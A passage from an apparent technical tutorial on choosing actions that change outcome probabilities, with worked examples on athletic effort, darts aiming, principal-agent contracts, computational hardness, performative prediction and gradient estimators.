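If the utilities are concave, the sum containing u″ is never positive, but the other two sums can have either sign. The sum containing p′ and u′ is positive when an action makes an outcome more likely while also making it relatively better, as with the app. The sum containing p″ is positive when the chance of a good outcome rises at an increasing rate, which can happen even if the agent has outcome-based preferences, so that u doesn't depend on a.

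### An effort with two peaks

Many real chances are S-shaped. A little preparation barely helps, somewhat more helps a lot, and eventually there is little left to gain. Suppose that an athlete can choose any effort a from 0 to 10, at a cost of 1 per unit, and wins with probability

p(a) = 1 / (1 + exp(5 − a)).

If winning is worth w, the value of her effort is w × p(a) − a.

| Effort | Chance of winning | Value if w = 7.9 | Value if w = 8 |
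|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.007 | 0.053 | 0.054 |
| 3.2 | 0.142 | −2.079 | −2.065 |
| 5 | 0.500 | −1.050 | −1.000 |
| 6.8 | 0.858 | −0.021 | 0.065 |
| 10 | 0.993 | −2.153 | −2.054 |

As the prize rises from 7.9 to 8, her best effort jumps from zero to about 6.8, and no effort level in between is best at any prize. The jump happens at a prize of about 7.99, where the two peaks in expected value are equally high.

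The slope of her value is w × p(a) × [1 − p(a)] − 1. At zero effort and a prize of 8, this is about −0.95, because the first unit of effort raises her chance of winning from 0.7% to only 1.8%. The unit between 5 and 6 raises it from 50% to 73%, which is worth nearly 1.85, but she has to put in the early units that barely raise her chance before she can reach it. The curve of her value bends upwards at every effort below 5 and downwards above it.

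So if she improves her plan in small steps, the result depends on where she starts. With a prize of 8, the slope is zero at an effort of about 3.24, the bottom of the valley between the two peaks. If she starts below that she will end at 0, and if she starts above it she will end at 6.76. Setting the slope to zero doesn't help much either. It gives her 3.24, which is a local minimum, as well as 6.76, and it misses zero effort, which is a peak only because effort can't be negative.

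The jump matters less to the athlete than to other people. If the prize is 7.9 and she makes the effort anyway, she loses only about 0.07 compared with doing nothing. But a coach or sponsor who relies on her winning will see her chance rise from 0.7% to 85% because of a tiny increase in the prize.

Expected value can have a single peak even when the chance of success is S-shaped. Suppose the athlete's effort were subtracted from her prize only when she won, as a bidder in a sealed auction pays only for a winning bid. The expected value of effort a would then be p(a) × (8 − a). The logarithm of this product is log p(a) + log(8 − a), and both terms are concave. Taking logarithms doesn't change which effort is best, so there is just one peak, at about 5.44. *Math 582g Convex Optimization* (Mohan, 2008) works through an easier textbook problem, in which a seller chooses things like advertising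 and price, within linear limits, to maximise the chance that a consumer buys. That chance is an S-shaped function of a linear score and always rises with it, so the seller only has to maximise the score.

Sinander's reformulation, in which the agent chooses the odds directly and produces them with the least effort, can also restore concavity. The athlete needs an effort of 4.72 to win 43% of the time, but she can win just as often with an average effort of 3.38 by tossing a coin to choose between efforts of 0 and 6.76. If she can randomise like this, the least average effort needed for each probability is a convex function of that probability, so her value is concave in the probability she chooses. But to find that least effort she still has to compare efforts that are far apart, which was the original difficulty.

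### Where to aim a dart

A player throwing a single dart chooses a point to aim at, the dart lands somewhere near it, and the region it lands in determines the score. The triple 20, a thin strip near the top of the board, is worth 60, more than any other region. In *A Statistician Plays Darts*, Tibshirani, Price and Taylor show that a player who wants the highest average score shouldn't always aim there. In their simplest model, darts land around the aim point in a normal (bell-shaped) distribution, with the same standard deviation σ in every direction.

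If s(z) is the score at point z and g(z − a) is the probability density of landing there after aiming at a, the expected score is

V(a) = ∫ s(z) · g(z − a) dz.

The expected score at each aim point is therefore a weighted average of the scores around it, with nearby points weighted most heavily. Calculating this average for every aim point gives a smooth surface of expected scores. This operation, called a convolution, works like blurring a photograph. When σ is very small, the surface looks almost like the board itself, with a sharp ridge at each triple. As σ grows, the ridges merge with the regions around them.

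The score for each part of the board doesn't depend on where the player aimed, so the expected score changes with the aim only because the odds change. Alternatively, we can use one of Dupačová's transformations, treating the player's error as random with fixed probabilities and writing the score as s(a + error), where a is the aim. The odds are then fixed, but the score for a given error still jumps as the aim moves, so it isn't concave and the surface of expected scores still has many peaks.

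Decent players mainly need to compare aiming at 20 with aiming at 19. The 20 sector lies between 5 and 1, and the 19 sector between 3 and 7. Suppose that a dart lands in the intended sector with probability q and is otherwise equally likely to land in either neighbour. Counting only single scores, aiming at 20 gives 20q + 3(1 − q) on average, and aiming at 19 gives 19q + 5(1 − q), so 20 is better only if q is greater than 2/3. Triples don't change this much, because every sector has the same rings, which multiply all the scores by about the same factor. A sector is about 32 millimetres wide at the triple ring, so two-thirds of the darts land inside it when σ is about 17 millimetres.

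Full calculations give nearly the same answer. *Analysing the standard dartboard*, a reworking of the Tibshirani model, finds that the triple 20 is the best target until σ reaches about 17 millimetres. By then the best expected score has fallen from 60 to about 20. The best aim then jumps to the triple 19, on the other side of the board. As σ increases further, the best aim gradually moves towards the bullseye, because aiming near the middle reduces the risk of missing the board. A player with a σ of 25 millimetres can expect at most 15.8 points per dart.

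Füllgraf and Gemmer (2024), in *Maximum Expected Reward Lines If Non Specialist (for darts)*, put the jump at a σ of 16 millimetres. Half the player's darts then land within about 18 millimetres of the aim point, a distance that is easier to measure than σ. They also considered players whose scatter is twice as large in one direction as in the other. The jump comes at a horizontal σ of 18 millimetres and a vertical σ of 9 if the scatter is larger horizontally, and at 18 and 36 if it is larger vertically. The horizontal σ is almost the same in all three cases, although the vertical one varies by a factor of four. This makes sense because, at the top of the board, a sideways error takes the dart into 5 or 1, while a vertical error usually leaves it in the 20 sector. The player with more vertical scatter has a further jump, to the 11 on the left of the board, when the horizontal σ reaches 23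 millimetres.

Füllgraf and Gemmer found that choosing the best aim gains up to 7.5 points per three darts over always aiming at the triple 20. According to an article by Tibshirani, as described in The Conversation, a poor player who aims at the triple 20 averages 10.2 points, compared with 12.8 for throwing at random. The choice matters little near a value of σ where the best aim jumps from one target to another, because the two targets are then about equally good. Once σ reaches about 60 millimetres, Füllgraf and Gemmer's best aim has almost no advantage over aiming at the bullseye.

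*Where to stand when playing darts?* (2020) shows that throwing more accurately can lower a player's best average score for some shapes of scatter but not others. If darts land evenly over a disc around the aim point, the best average score is 18.45 with a disc radius of 33.6 millimetres but 18.60 with a radius of 35.7. A simpler target, made of stripes one unit wide that are alternately worth 1 and 0, shows how this can happen. If throws spread evenly over a width of two units, they average 1/2 wherever the player aims. If they spread evenly over three units, the player can cover two stripes worth 1 and one worth 0, and average 2/3.

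With normal scatter, a player with a smaller σ can always do at least as well as a less accurate one. The steadier player could match the other's scatter by adding a random error of the right size to each aim, but would do at least as well by aiming every time at the best of the points this produces. This argument fails when the scatter is even over a disc, because adding an independent error to an even scatter over a small disc doesn't produce an even scatter over a slightly larger one.

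Füllgraf and Gemmer assume that a player is equally accurate everywhere on the board. *Play Like the Pros?* (2020) describes this assumption as too simple for professionals, who practise throwing at particular targets. A player who is unusually accurate at the triple 20 should keep aiming there for longer than these figures suggest.

### The first-order approach

An employer who offers a bonus has to predict how hard the employee will choose to work, so the employer's maximisation problem contains the employee's. Economists call the employer the principal and the employee the agent. The principal wants a contract under which the intended level of effort is better for the agent than every alternative. That gives one condition for each alternative, and as *Local Incentive Compatibility in Moral Hazard Problems* explains, it is generally difficult to tell which conditions will affect the best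 contract.

The *first-order approach* replaces all these conditions with a single one, that the slope of the agent's expected utility must be zero at the intended effort. This condition rules out gains from working slightly more or less. If the agent's expected utility is concave in effort, it also rules out gains from larger changes. If it isn't concave, the principal may design the contract for an effort that the agent won't choose.

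Suppose the athlete's sponsor gains 25 if she wins and offers her a prize w for winning, but can't see her effort. Under the first-order approach, the sponsor assumes that w × p(a) × [1 − p(a)] = 1 and chooses the prize that maximises p(a) × (25 − w) under that condition. That prize is 6.25, and the sponsor expects an effort of 6.39, an 80% chance of winning and a net gain of 15.

The slope is zero at an effort of 6.39, which is a local peak, but that effort gives the athlete a utility of −1.39, while doing nothing gives her 0.04. She therefore does nothing and wins 0.7% of the time. The sponsor's expected gain is 0.13, less than the 0.17 from offering no prize. A prize of 8 would have given the sponsor about 14.5. The first-order approach fails here because it leaves out the condition that effort must give the athlete more utility than doing nothing.

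Early work on incentives assumed that the first-order approach was valid. The economist James Mirrlees showed that it isn't always, in a paper he circulated in 1975 and published in 1999. Rogerson (1985), in *The First-Order Approach to Principal-Agent Problems*, calls it "generally invalid" and gives conditions under which it works.

One of these conditions is the *monotone likelihood ratio property*, which means that higher output is stronger evidence that the agent worked hard. It ensures that the best contract pays more for more output. The other is *convexity of the distribution function*, which means that each additional unit of effort raises the chance of exceeding any given level of output by less than the previous unit did.

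To see why they are sufficient, number the possible outputs from lowest to highest, and let v be the agent's utility from the pay for each one. The agent's expected utility from pay is

v(y₁) + Σₖ [v(yₖ) − v(yₖ₋₁)] · p(output is at least yₖ | a), with k running from 2 upwards.

The first condition makes every difference in square brackets positive or zero, and the second makes every probability concave in a, so the sum is concave. Subtracting a convex cost of effort leaves it concave, so the first-order approach is valid. The athlete's case satisfies the condition on likelihoods, because winning is evidence of effort. But it violates the condition on the distribution function, because her chance of winning has increasing returns up to an effort of 5.

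That condition also excludes many ordinary cases. If output is the agent's effort plus a normally distributed error, the chance of exceeding any target is S-shaped in effort. Jewitt (1988), in *Justifying the First-Order Approach to Principal-Agent Problems*, rejected the condition as too restrictive and offered alternatives, which work partly by making the agent's utility from pay concave in output. This helps when output is effort plus an error, because effort doesn't change the error's probabilities. For each value of the error, the agent's utility is then concave in effort, so the average over those values is concave too, as it was for the runner's water.

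However, this approach restricts the contract. Stock options pay nothing below some level of output and an increasing amount above it, so pay bends upwards at that level. *Limited liability*, the rule that an employer can't make an employee pay for bad results, creates a similar bend. Without limited liability, though, there may be no optimal contract. Azevedo and Wolff (2025), in *Broad Validity of the First-Order Approach in Moral Hazard*, point out that this happens in a standard example with normal errors and logarithmic utility. The approach is then valid only vacuously, because there is no optimal contract for it to find.

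Azevedo and Wolff think economists have been too pessimistic about the approach. They prove that, under their assumptions about output and utility, it is valid for any intended effort above zero if the agent has a good enough alternative elsewhere. In their main example, output has a standard deviation of $50,000 and the agent starts with $50,000. The approach fails when the alternative is worth −$1,000 to the agent, but it works for all the positive values they illustrate. An agent with poor alternatives will accept a harsh contract that pays nothing unless output is quite high, and may then prefer to give up. The principal has to pay something over a wider range of outputs to attract an agent with better alternatives, so giving up becomes less attractive than working as intended.

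The result relies on high output being strong evidence of effort. With a Student's t-distribution, which resembles the normal distribution but produces extreme results more often, very high output may just be luck. Azevedo and Wolff give an example of this kind in which the approach fails whenever the principal can make a profit. So the principal can sensibly use the approach to find a candidate contract, but should then check the agent's utility over the whole range of efforts. For the athlete, that would have meant comparing an effort of 6.39 with zero.

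### When there is no best action

With a continuous range of actions, there may be no best action. Suppose an agent chooses a from 0 to 2 and has utility 10w − a, where w is 1 if it wins and 0 if it doesn't. It wins half the time if a is 1 or less, and always if a is greater than 1. At a = 1 the expected utility is 4. At a = 1.1 it is 8.9, at 1.01 it is 8.99, and so on towards 9. But no action gives 9, because at a = 1 the agent wins only half the time, and for any choice above 1 there is a better one that is slightly smaller but still above 1.

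The odds in this example come from *Utility Maximization Under Endogenous Uncertainty* (Gupta, 2025), a preprint about when a best action exists. The economist John Kennan answered that question for fixed distributions in 1981, under mild assumptions. Gupta allows the distribution to change with the action. The result requires the set of actions to be compact, which for a range of numbers means that it is bounded and includes its endpoints. Utility must also vary continuously with the action, at a similar rate for all outcomes. The main new condition is that, for any quantity with a finite average, the average at an action a is at least as high as any limit that the averages approach as the action approaches a. The example violates this condition because the average number of wins approaches 1 as a falls towards 1, but is only 1/2 at a = 1.

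The proof is sound given these assumptions. The expected utility can't drop at the end of a sequence of better and better actions, so it reaches its highest value somewhere. But the new condition applies to every quantity and to its negative, so it rules out upward jumps as well as downward ones. If the agent always won when a ≥ 1, then a = 1 would be the best action, with a utility of 9, but the condition would still fail. Gupta notes that the condition is only needed for the agent's actual utility function, and gives a weaker version for agents who always prefer a higher outcome.

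Gupta also offers a simpler test. According to his first lemma, the condition holds whenever the probability density of each outcome is a continuous function of the action. The proof exchanges a limit and an integral, and this step isn't always legitimate. Suppose that an agent cares only about money and chooses a from 0 to 1. With probability 1 − a it gets a random prize from an exponential distribution with mean 1, and with probability a it gets one from an exponential distribution with mean 1/a. If a is 0, it always gets the ordinary prize. The density of a prize x is

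(1 − a) · exp(−x) + a² · exp(−ax),

which is continuous in a for every x, including at a = 0. For any a above 0, the expected prize is (1 − a) × 1 + a × (1/a) = 2 − a. The agent therefore wants a to be as small as possible. But at a = 0 the large prizes disappear and the expected prize falls to 1. The expected prize gets as close to 2 as we like but never reaches it, so there is no best action, even though the density passes Gupta's test.

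The large prizes become rarer as a falls, but they grow at the same rate, so their contribution to the average never shrinks. A bound on utility prevents this. If utility always lies between −M and M, the expected utilities under two densities can't differ by more than M times the total difference between the densities. That total difference shrinks to zero when densities converge to another density at every point, so the lemma is correct for bounded utilities. It also holds under the weaker condition that a single function with a finite integral bounds utility times density for all nearby actions. Gupta is right that his theorem, unlike Kennan's, doesn't need a bounding function, but the lemma does. Azevedo and Wolff explicitly assume such a bound because they have to differentiate under an integral.

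This problem doesn't arise in the darts or match examples, because dart scores can't exceed 60 and a match has only a few possible results. With finitely many outcomes, a best action exists if the probabilities and utilities vary continuously with the action and the set of actions is compact. Even when there is no best action, the agent can get as close as it likes to the upper limit of expected value. In the example with the jump, choosing 1.001 falls only 0.001 short of that limit. The practical danger is searching for a best action without checking that one exists.

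### How hard the problem is for a computer

The athlete can find her best level of effort by calculating the expected value of a thousand levels and picking the highest, and a darts player can do the same for each square millimetre of the board. This becomes impractical when an action has many parts. If an agent has to set ten quantities and tries 100 values of each, it has 10²⁰ combinations to check.

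A problem is *NP-hard* if a fast method for solving every case of it would also give a fast method for a huge family of other problems, including many that people have studied for decades without finding a fast method. "Fast" here means that the time grows no faster than some power of the size of the problem. Most experts think no fast method exists for any NP-hard problem.

Finding the best action can be NP-hard even if all the probabilities and utilities are linear. Suppose that there are n lamps, that wires connect some pairs of them, and that each lamp has a dial that the agent can set from 0 to 1. Lamp i lights with probability xᵢ/n, where xᵢ is the setting of its dial, and at most one lamp lights. If lamp i lights, the agent gets 1 − xⱼ for each lamp j that shares a wire with it. The expected value is

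V(x) = (1/n) · Σᵢ xᵢ · Σⱼ (1 − xⱼ), with j running over the lamps wired to i.

If the lamps' probabilities were fixed, the agent would turn every dial to 0. But here a lamp never lights if its dial is at 0. V is linear in each dial separately, so at least one best setting has every dial at 0 or 1. The value of such a setting is 1/n times the number of wires that join a dial at 1 to a dial at 0. The agent therefore has to divide the lamps into two groups with as many wires as possible between them. This is the maximum-cut problem, which is NP-hard. The *Lecture Notes* (2019) on optimisation for machine learning use the same problem to show that optimising a quadratic function over a convex set is NP-hard in general.

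With outcome-based preferences and linear probabilities, the expected value is linear and easy to maximise. S-shaped probabilities make the problem hard again. Suppose a candidate has 12 units of effort to divide among three constituencies, and her chance in each follows the athlete's curve. She can expect to win 0.81 seats if she puts 4 units into each, but 1.47 if she puts 6 into each of two and abandons the third. She therefore first has to decide which seats to contest, and with many constituencies of different kinds, the number of possible combinations is very large. Udell and Boyd (2014) prove in *Maximizing a Sum of Sigmoids* that maximising a sum of S-shaped functions over a convex set is NP-hard.

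*DELMU* (2018), a paper on mobile networks, repeats the core of Udell and Boyd's proof. The proof starts with the problem of finding whole numbers, each 0 or 1, that satisfy a list of linear constraints. Each number r is then allowed to take any value from 0 to 1, and the agent receives r(r − 1) for each one. That amount is zero when r is 0 or 1 and negative in between, so the agent can reach a total of zero only if the original problem has a solution. The function r(r − 1) curves upwards throughout, which their definition of S-shaped allows.

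*Optimization under Decision-Dependent Uncertainty* (Nohadani and Sharma, 2016) has a related result for robust optimisation, which has a different objective from maximising expected value. In robust optimisation, the agent has no probabilities, only a set of possible values for the uncertain quantities, and its plan has to satisfy the constraints for every value in the set. In one example, a driver knows that roads may turn out to be up to 50% longer than planned, with a limit on the total increase. The route that is shortest on paper is 95 units long but could turn out to be 127. The route with the best worst case has a maximum length of about 110. If the driver can also improve one road so that it lengthens by at most 10%, another route has a maximum of about 108.

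Robust linear problems are tractable when the uncertain quantities lie in a fixed set bounded by linear inequalities. Nohadani and Sharma prove that the problems become NP-complete if the limits in those inequalities are linear functions of the decision, plus constants. (NP-complete problems are the NP-hard problems whose solutions are easy to check.) The proof uses a logical puzzle called 3-SAT, in which the task is to decide whether statements can be labelled true or false so that m conditions all hold. Each condition requires at least one of three statements to be true. The agent gives each statement a value from 0 to 1, and each condition has an uncertain payment that can range from the highest value among its three statements up to 1. In the worst case each payment equals that highest value, so the agent can guarantee a total of m only if every condition contains a statement with the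 value 1, which means that the puzzle has a solution.

*Distributionally Robust Optimization with Decision Dependent Ambiguity Sets* (2018) also describes this as a result about robust linear programs, so it doesn't directly address maximising an expected value. The lamp and constituency examples are better evidence about that problem, because in them the agent averages over probabilities that depend on its action.

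When an agent makes several decisions in sequence, the problem may be harder still. In *Computational complexity of stochastic programming problems*, Dyer and Stougie (2006) show that certain problems with many stages, in which earlier decisions change the later distributions, are PSPACE-hard. This means they are at least as hard as every problem a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, including all the NP-complete problems. Even when the distributions are fixed, the average over many random quantities can be hard to calculate for a single action. Dyer and Stougie also argue that two-stage problems with independent random quantities are as hard as counting the solutions to a difficult puzzle. *A Comment on “Computational Complexity of Stochastic Programming Problems”* corrects a mistake in their proof and shows that even finding a sufficiently accurate approximation is that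 hard.

An agent can avoid these difficulties if its problem is concave. Concavity is easy to check for a single effort level, but there is no fast general test for many variables. *Recognizing Signomial Convexity is Hard* (2026) proves that recognising convexity is NP-hard for signomials, which are sums of terms that each multiply powers of the variables by a positive or negative number. Signomials include all polynomials in positive variables, so multiplying probabilities by utilities can easily produce them.

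All these results are about the worst case. If experts are right that NP-hard problems have no fast general method, then no fast method can solve every problem of a given kind, but a particular problem may still be easy. Udell and Boyd's algorithm can take exponentially long in the worst case, yet they report that it finds approximate solutions very quickly on problems of practical interest.

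## Methods for finding the best action

No fast method is likely to solve every problem in which the action changes the probabilities, but several methods work well when the problem has helpful structure. The most tempting one replaces the problem with a series of ordinary problems in which the probabilities are fixed. In each round, the agent picks the best action for the current probabilities, then re-estimates them from the results. It repeats this until its choice stops changing.

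### Choosing, re-estimating and choosing again

Suppose that the athlete who can either train or rest has been training and wins 70% of her matches. If she treats 0.7 as fixed, training is worth 5.6 and resting 7.6, so she rests. She then wins only 30% of the time. If she now treats 0.3 as fixed, training is worth 2.4 and resting 4.4, so she keeps resting, even though training would raise her chance of winning back to 70% and be worth 5.6. She would end up resting wherever she started, because resting is better by 2 for any fixed chance of winning.

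She can't learn from her new records that she is wrong to value training at 2.4, because she no longer trains. She expects 4.4 from resting, and she gets it.

The same thing happens with a continuous range of actions. Repeated re-optimisation leaves the change in the odds out of the slope, so it stops where the remaining term, the change in utility at the current odds, is zero.

### Stable choices and optimal choices

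*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) introduced the distinction between a choice that this procedure leaves unchanged and the best choice. The paper studies predictions that influence what they predict. For example, a bank that thinks a customer is likely to default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. When a predictor becomes less accurate, its owners usually retrain it on newer data, which amounts to another round of re-optimisation.

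An action a* is *performatively stable* if it is the best action for the odds that it produces itself, so that it maximises

Σₒ p(o|a*) · u(a, o)

over all actions a. It is *performatively optimal* if it maximises the true expected value, Σₒ p(o|a) · u(a, o). For the athlete, resting is stable but not optimal, and training is optimal but not stable.

Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference with biased coins. One kind of coin favours heads, the other favours tails, and the forecast itself makes the coin more biased. Suppose a forecaster gives a probability of heads of 0.5 + θ for the first kind and 0.5 − θ for the second, and the true probabilities are 0.7 + 0.2θ and 0.3 − 0.2θ. The forecaster wants to minimise the average squared error. A forecaster who starts with θ = 0 and keeps re-optimising will move to 0.2, 0.24, 0.248 and so on towards 0.25, where the forecast for the first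 kind of coin is 75% and it lands heads 75% of the time.

But the optimal θ is 1/3. The forecast is then 83%, although the coin lands heads only 77% of the time. The forecaster accepts some inaccuracy because a more extreme forecast makes the coin more lopsided, and lopsided coins are easier to predict. The average squared error falls from 0.1875 to 0.1833.

### When repeating the procedure works

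Perdomo and colleagues prove that the procedure converges under three conditions, stated for an agent minimising a loss. First, the loss must be strongly convex in the action, which means that it curves upwards at least as much as a parabola with second derivative γ. Second, the slope of the loss must change at a rate of at most β as the action or the outcome changes. Third, changing the action by one unit must not shift the distribution of outcomes by more than ε. They measure this shift by the earth mover's distance, which is the smallest average distance that probability must move to turn one distribution into the other.

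Under these conditions, each round multiplies the distance from the stable point by at most εβ/γ. If that ratio is below 1, the agent's choices approach a single stable point. The choices may never settle if any of the conditions fails. For example, suppose all drivers avoid a road when the forecast chance of a jam is at least 50%, and take it otherwise. After a high forecast, there is no jam, so the forecaster switches to 0%. Then everyone takes the road and it jams, so the forecaster switches to 100%, and the forecasts keep alternating forever.

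Even if the choices do settle, they may settle in the wrong place. Perdomo and colleagues prove that the distance between a stable point and an optimal one is at most

2Lε/γ,

where L limits how much the loss can change when the outcome changes by one unit. Suppose that an athlete can choose any amount of training a from 0 to 1. She wins with probability 0.3 + 0.4a, a win is worth 1, and training costs her a²/2. With the odds held fixed, training has a cost and no benefit, so the stable choice is 0, which is worth 0.30. The optimal choice is 0.4, which is worth 0.38. Here L and γ are 1 and ε is 0.4, so the theorem allows a distance of up to 0.8, twice the actual one.

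If training costs ten times as much, γ is 10 and the optimal choice falls to 0.04. The stable choice is then close to the optimal one, but only because training is too expensive to be much use. If training costs the original amount but a win is worth 2, the optimal choice is 0.8, and the procedure still settles on 0 after one round. The condition for convergence doesn't involve L, so quick convergence isn't evidence that a choice is good.

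*Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) notes that stable solutions can be far from optimal, so it optimises the true objective instead. *Wasserstein Robust Performative Prediction via Lagrangian Relaxation* (2026) points out that the gap between the stable and optimal points comes from the problem rather than the algorithm, so a better algorithm for finding the stable point wouldn't help. A survey, *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), gives two reasons to prefer stability anyway: it is easier to certify, and the main methods require only retraining. Those are good reasons for someone who wants forecasts that stay accurate, but much weaker ones for someone who wants to win a match.

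### Stability when influence is strong

Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) show in *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* that finding an approximately stable point becomes PPAD-complete almost as soon as εβ/γ passes 1. The problem is then as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium in a general game, for which experts don't expect a fast method. The result holds even if the loss is quadratic and the distribution shifts in proportion to the action. They also show that any method relying on rounds of re-optimisation needs exponentially many rounds in the worst case.

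*The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) avoids this difficulty by letting the agent randomise. It uses *no-regret* algorithms, which choose a sequence of actions that does almost as well on average as the best single action would have done on the same results. If the agent picks at random from that sequence, its mixture of actions is approximately stable, however the actions affect the probabilities of outcomes. In the traffic example, one such algorithm always announces the proportion of past days with a jam. Its forecasts stay near 50%, and the road jams about half the time.

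But the same theorem leads the athlete to the wrong action. If she trains a fraction q of the time, she would have scored 2q more on average by always resting, given the same wins and losses. An approximately stable mixture must therefore have a small q, so a no-regret algorithm will have her resting almost every day. This comparison is wrong for her because she wouldn't have had the same wins and losses if she had always rested. Farina and Perdomo don't claim that stable mixtures are optimal, and they treat optimality as a separate goal.

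### Moving the action into the payoff

To find the optimal action, the agent has to account for how it affects the odds. One way is to rewrite the outcome as a formula that combines the action with some luck whose distribution never changes. Suppose that a bowls player wants her ball to stop at a marker. If she aims a metres beyond the marker, the ball stops o metres beyond it, where o is normally distributed with mean a and standard deviation σ. We can write this as

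o = a + σz,

where z has a standard normal distribution, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If her utility is −o², then

V(a) = E[−(a + σz)²] = −a² − σ².

The aim now appears in the payoff instead of the distribution, and the best aim is the marker. The same change of variables also works when the payoff is too complicated for a formula. She can draw a thousand values of z, use those same values to calculate each aim's average payoff, and pick the aim with the highest average.

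Using the same luck for every aim also makes comparisons more precise. Suppose that σ is 1 and she compares aiming 0.9 metres beyond the marker with aiming 1 metre beyond it. The true difference in expected payoff is 0.19. If she draws fresh luck for each aim, the difference between two payoffs has a standard deviation of about 3.4. If she uses the same z for both, the difference is 0.19 + 0.2z, which has a standard deviation of 0.2. With fresh luck, she would need about 280 times as many draws to get the same precision.

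*Solving Two-Stage Programs with Endogenous Uncertainty via Random Variable Transformation* (Bazotte, Carvalho and Vidal, 2025) applies this approach to decisions made in two stages. The rewritten problem can still be hard to solve. Dupačová notes that the properties of the rewritten payoff depend on how the original payoff varies with the action and the outcome jointly. For example, the utility a × o is linear in a for each fixed outcome o. Substituting o = a + z gives a² + az, which curves upwards, so an agent searching in small steps can get stuck at the wrong end of the range of actions.

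### When the payoff jumps

An agent with many quantities to set can't try every combination, so it usually estimates the slope of its expected value and moves uphill. With the change of variables, the obvious method is to find the slope of the payoff for each draw of z, holding z fixed, and average the slopes. For the bowls player, the slope for each draw is −2(a + σz), which has the correct average, −2a.

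But this method fails if the payoff is discontinuous. For example, a long jumper has only one jump and wants the greatest expected distance. She travels 700 centimetres from where her foot leaves the ground, but officials measure the jump from a line, so if she takes off behind it, she loses the distance between her foot and the line. If her foot goes over the line, the jump doesn't count. She aims m centimetres behind the line, and her foot lands m + 5z centimetres behind it.

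For almost every fixed z, aiming one centimetre further back either shortens her jump by a centimetre or, if she is over the line anyway, makes no difference. The averaged slope is therefore negative for every m, so following it would keep moving her aim forward. At m = 5 the averaged slope is −0.84, but the true slope is about +33, because each extra centimetre of margin prevents some fouls, and each prevented foul adds about 7 metres. The averaged slope omits this gain because a draw of z almost never falls exactly where a small change of aim turns a foul into a valid jump. Her best aim is about 14 centimetres behind the line, which gives an expected distance of about 684 centimetres, compared with 348 for aiming at the line itself.

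The change of variables is still correct here. If she compares the average payoffs of different aims using the same thousand draws, she will find roughly the right margin. The mistake is to assume that averaging the slopes of the individual payoffs gives the slope of the average payoff.

An outcome that is either a win or a loss is the extreme case. We can model a free throw as going in if z is less than p(a), where z is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. Then, for almost any fixed z, a tiny change in technique doesn't change the result. If the player cares only about scoring, every slope is zero. If her payoff also includes a penalty for effort, only the slope of that penalty remains. Averaging the slopes then leaves out the effect of technique on her chances of scoring, which is the same term that repeated re-optimisation leaves out.

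### The likelihood-ratio gradient

Another method leaves the action in the distribution. For a continuous outcome, the two terms in the slope of expected value are integrals instead of sums:

V′(a) = ∫ u′(a, o) · p(o|a) do + ∫ u(a, o) · p′(o|a) do.

The second integral isn't yet an average over outcomes, because p′ isn't a probability density. But the derivative of log p is p′/p, so p′ equals p times the derivative of log p. Substituting this gives

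V′(a) = E[u′(a, o) + u(a, o) · (log p(o|a))′],

where the average is over the outcomes that action a produces. The agent can therefore take action a many times, calculate the quantity in brackets for each outcome, and average the results. This is the *likelihood-ratio gradient*, and the same formula works for discrete outcomes.

The agent looks at which outcomes a small increase in a would make more likely, and checks whether those outcomes tend to be good. The payoff can be discontinuous in the outcome, because the formula never differentiates it with respect to the outcome. For the long jumper, the average equals the true slope, +33.

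The method is most useful when the agent knows how its action changes the first link in a chain of events but not the rest. Suppose a tennis player serves wide with probability q and down the middle otherwise. She wins 70% of points after a wide serve and 60% after a serve down the middle, but doesn't know this. The derivative of log p is 1/q for a wide serve and −1/(1 − q) for a serve down the middle. If q is 0.5, she records +2 when she wins a point after serving wide, −2 when she wins one after serving down the middle, and 0 when she loses. The average is 0.5 × 0.7 × 2 − 0.5 × 0.6 × 2 = 0.1, which is the correct slope. She doesn't need a model of her opponent, as long as the opponent doesn't react to changes in q.

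The individual scores have a standard deviation of about 1.6, so she needs over 1,000 serves to estimate the slope of 0.1 with a standard error of 0.05. She can reduce this number by subtracting a constant, called a *baseline*, from the utility of every outcome. This doesn't change the average score, because the effect of changing odds depends only on differences in utility. With a baseline of 0.65, her overall rate of winning points, she needs about 360 serves.

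### Which gradient is less noisy

We can compare the two gradients exactly for the bowls player. The derivative of log p is (o − a)/σ², or z/σ, so the likelihood-ratio gradient from one throw is −(a + σz)² · z/σ. Both methods have an average of −2a. Their variances are

change of variables: 4σ²

likelihood ratio: a⁴/σ² + 14a² + 15σ².

If she aims one metre beyond the marker, the true slope is −2 and the variances are as follows. The last column uses −1, her utility at the aim point, as a baseline.

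| Scatter σ | Change of variables | Likelihood ratio | Likelihood ratio with baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 metre | 4 | 30 | 23 |
| 0.1 metres | 0.04 | 114 | 8.2 |

As the player becomes more accurate, the estimate from the change of variables improves, but the plain likelihood-ratio estimate gets worse. Her throws then land close together and have nearly the same utility, and the likelihood-ratio method estimates the slope by multiplying those utilities by large positive and negative numbers that almost cancel. A baseline removes most of this noise, but at a σ of 0.1 the variance is still about 200 times as high as with the change of variables.

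The change of variables is therefore usually the better choice when the payoff is smooth and the agent knows how action and luck combine to produce the outcome. The likelihood-ratio gradient is better for outcomes such as wins, losses and fouls, but it fails if the action changes which outcomes are possible. Suppose that action a makes the outcome equally likely to be anywhere between a and a + 1, and that utility equals the outcome. The expected value is a + 1/2, so its slope is 1. But the density is 1 wherever an outcome can occur, so the derivative of its logarithm is 0 and the likelihood-ratio method gives a slope of 0. The change of variables gives the correct slope of 1 on every draw.

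An agent can also use likelihood ratios to evaluate a new action b from the outcomes of an old action a, weighting each outcome by p(o|b)/p(o|a). This works well only for small changes. If both distributions are normal with the same σ and their means are one σ apart, the variance of the weights is 1.7. If the means are three σ apart, the variance is about 8,100, and a few rare outcomes determine nearly the whole estimate.

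*Performative gradient descent* uses such estimates to approximate the gradient of the true objective, which is how the review *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) distinguishes it from retraining. The review also covers methods that estimate the gradient by evaluating the objective at sampled points. Miller and colleagues give conditions on the loss and the distribution shift under which the true objective is convex, so that gradient descent leads to the best action. They also develop algorithms that exploit this structure and need less data than general-purpose methods. Without such conditions, an agent that follows the exact gradient may still end up at a local minimum that isn't the best action.

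### Decisions in two stages

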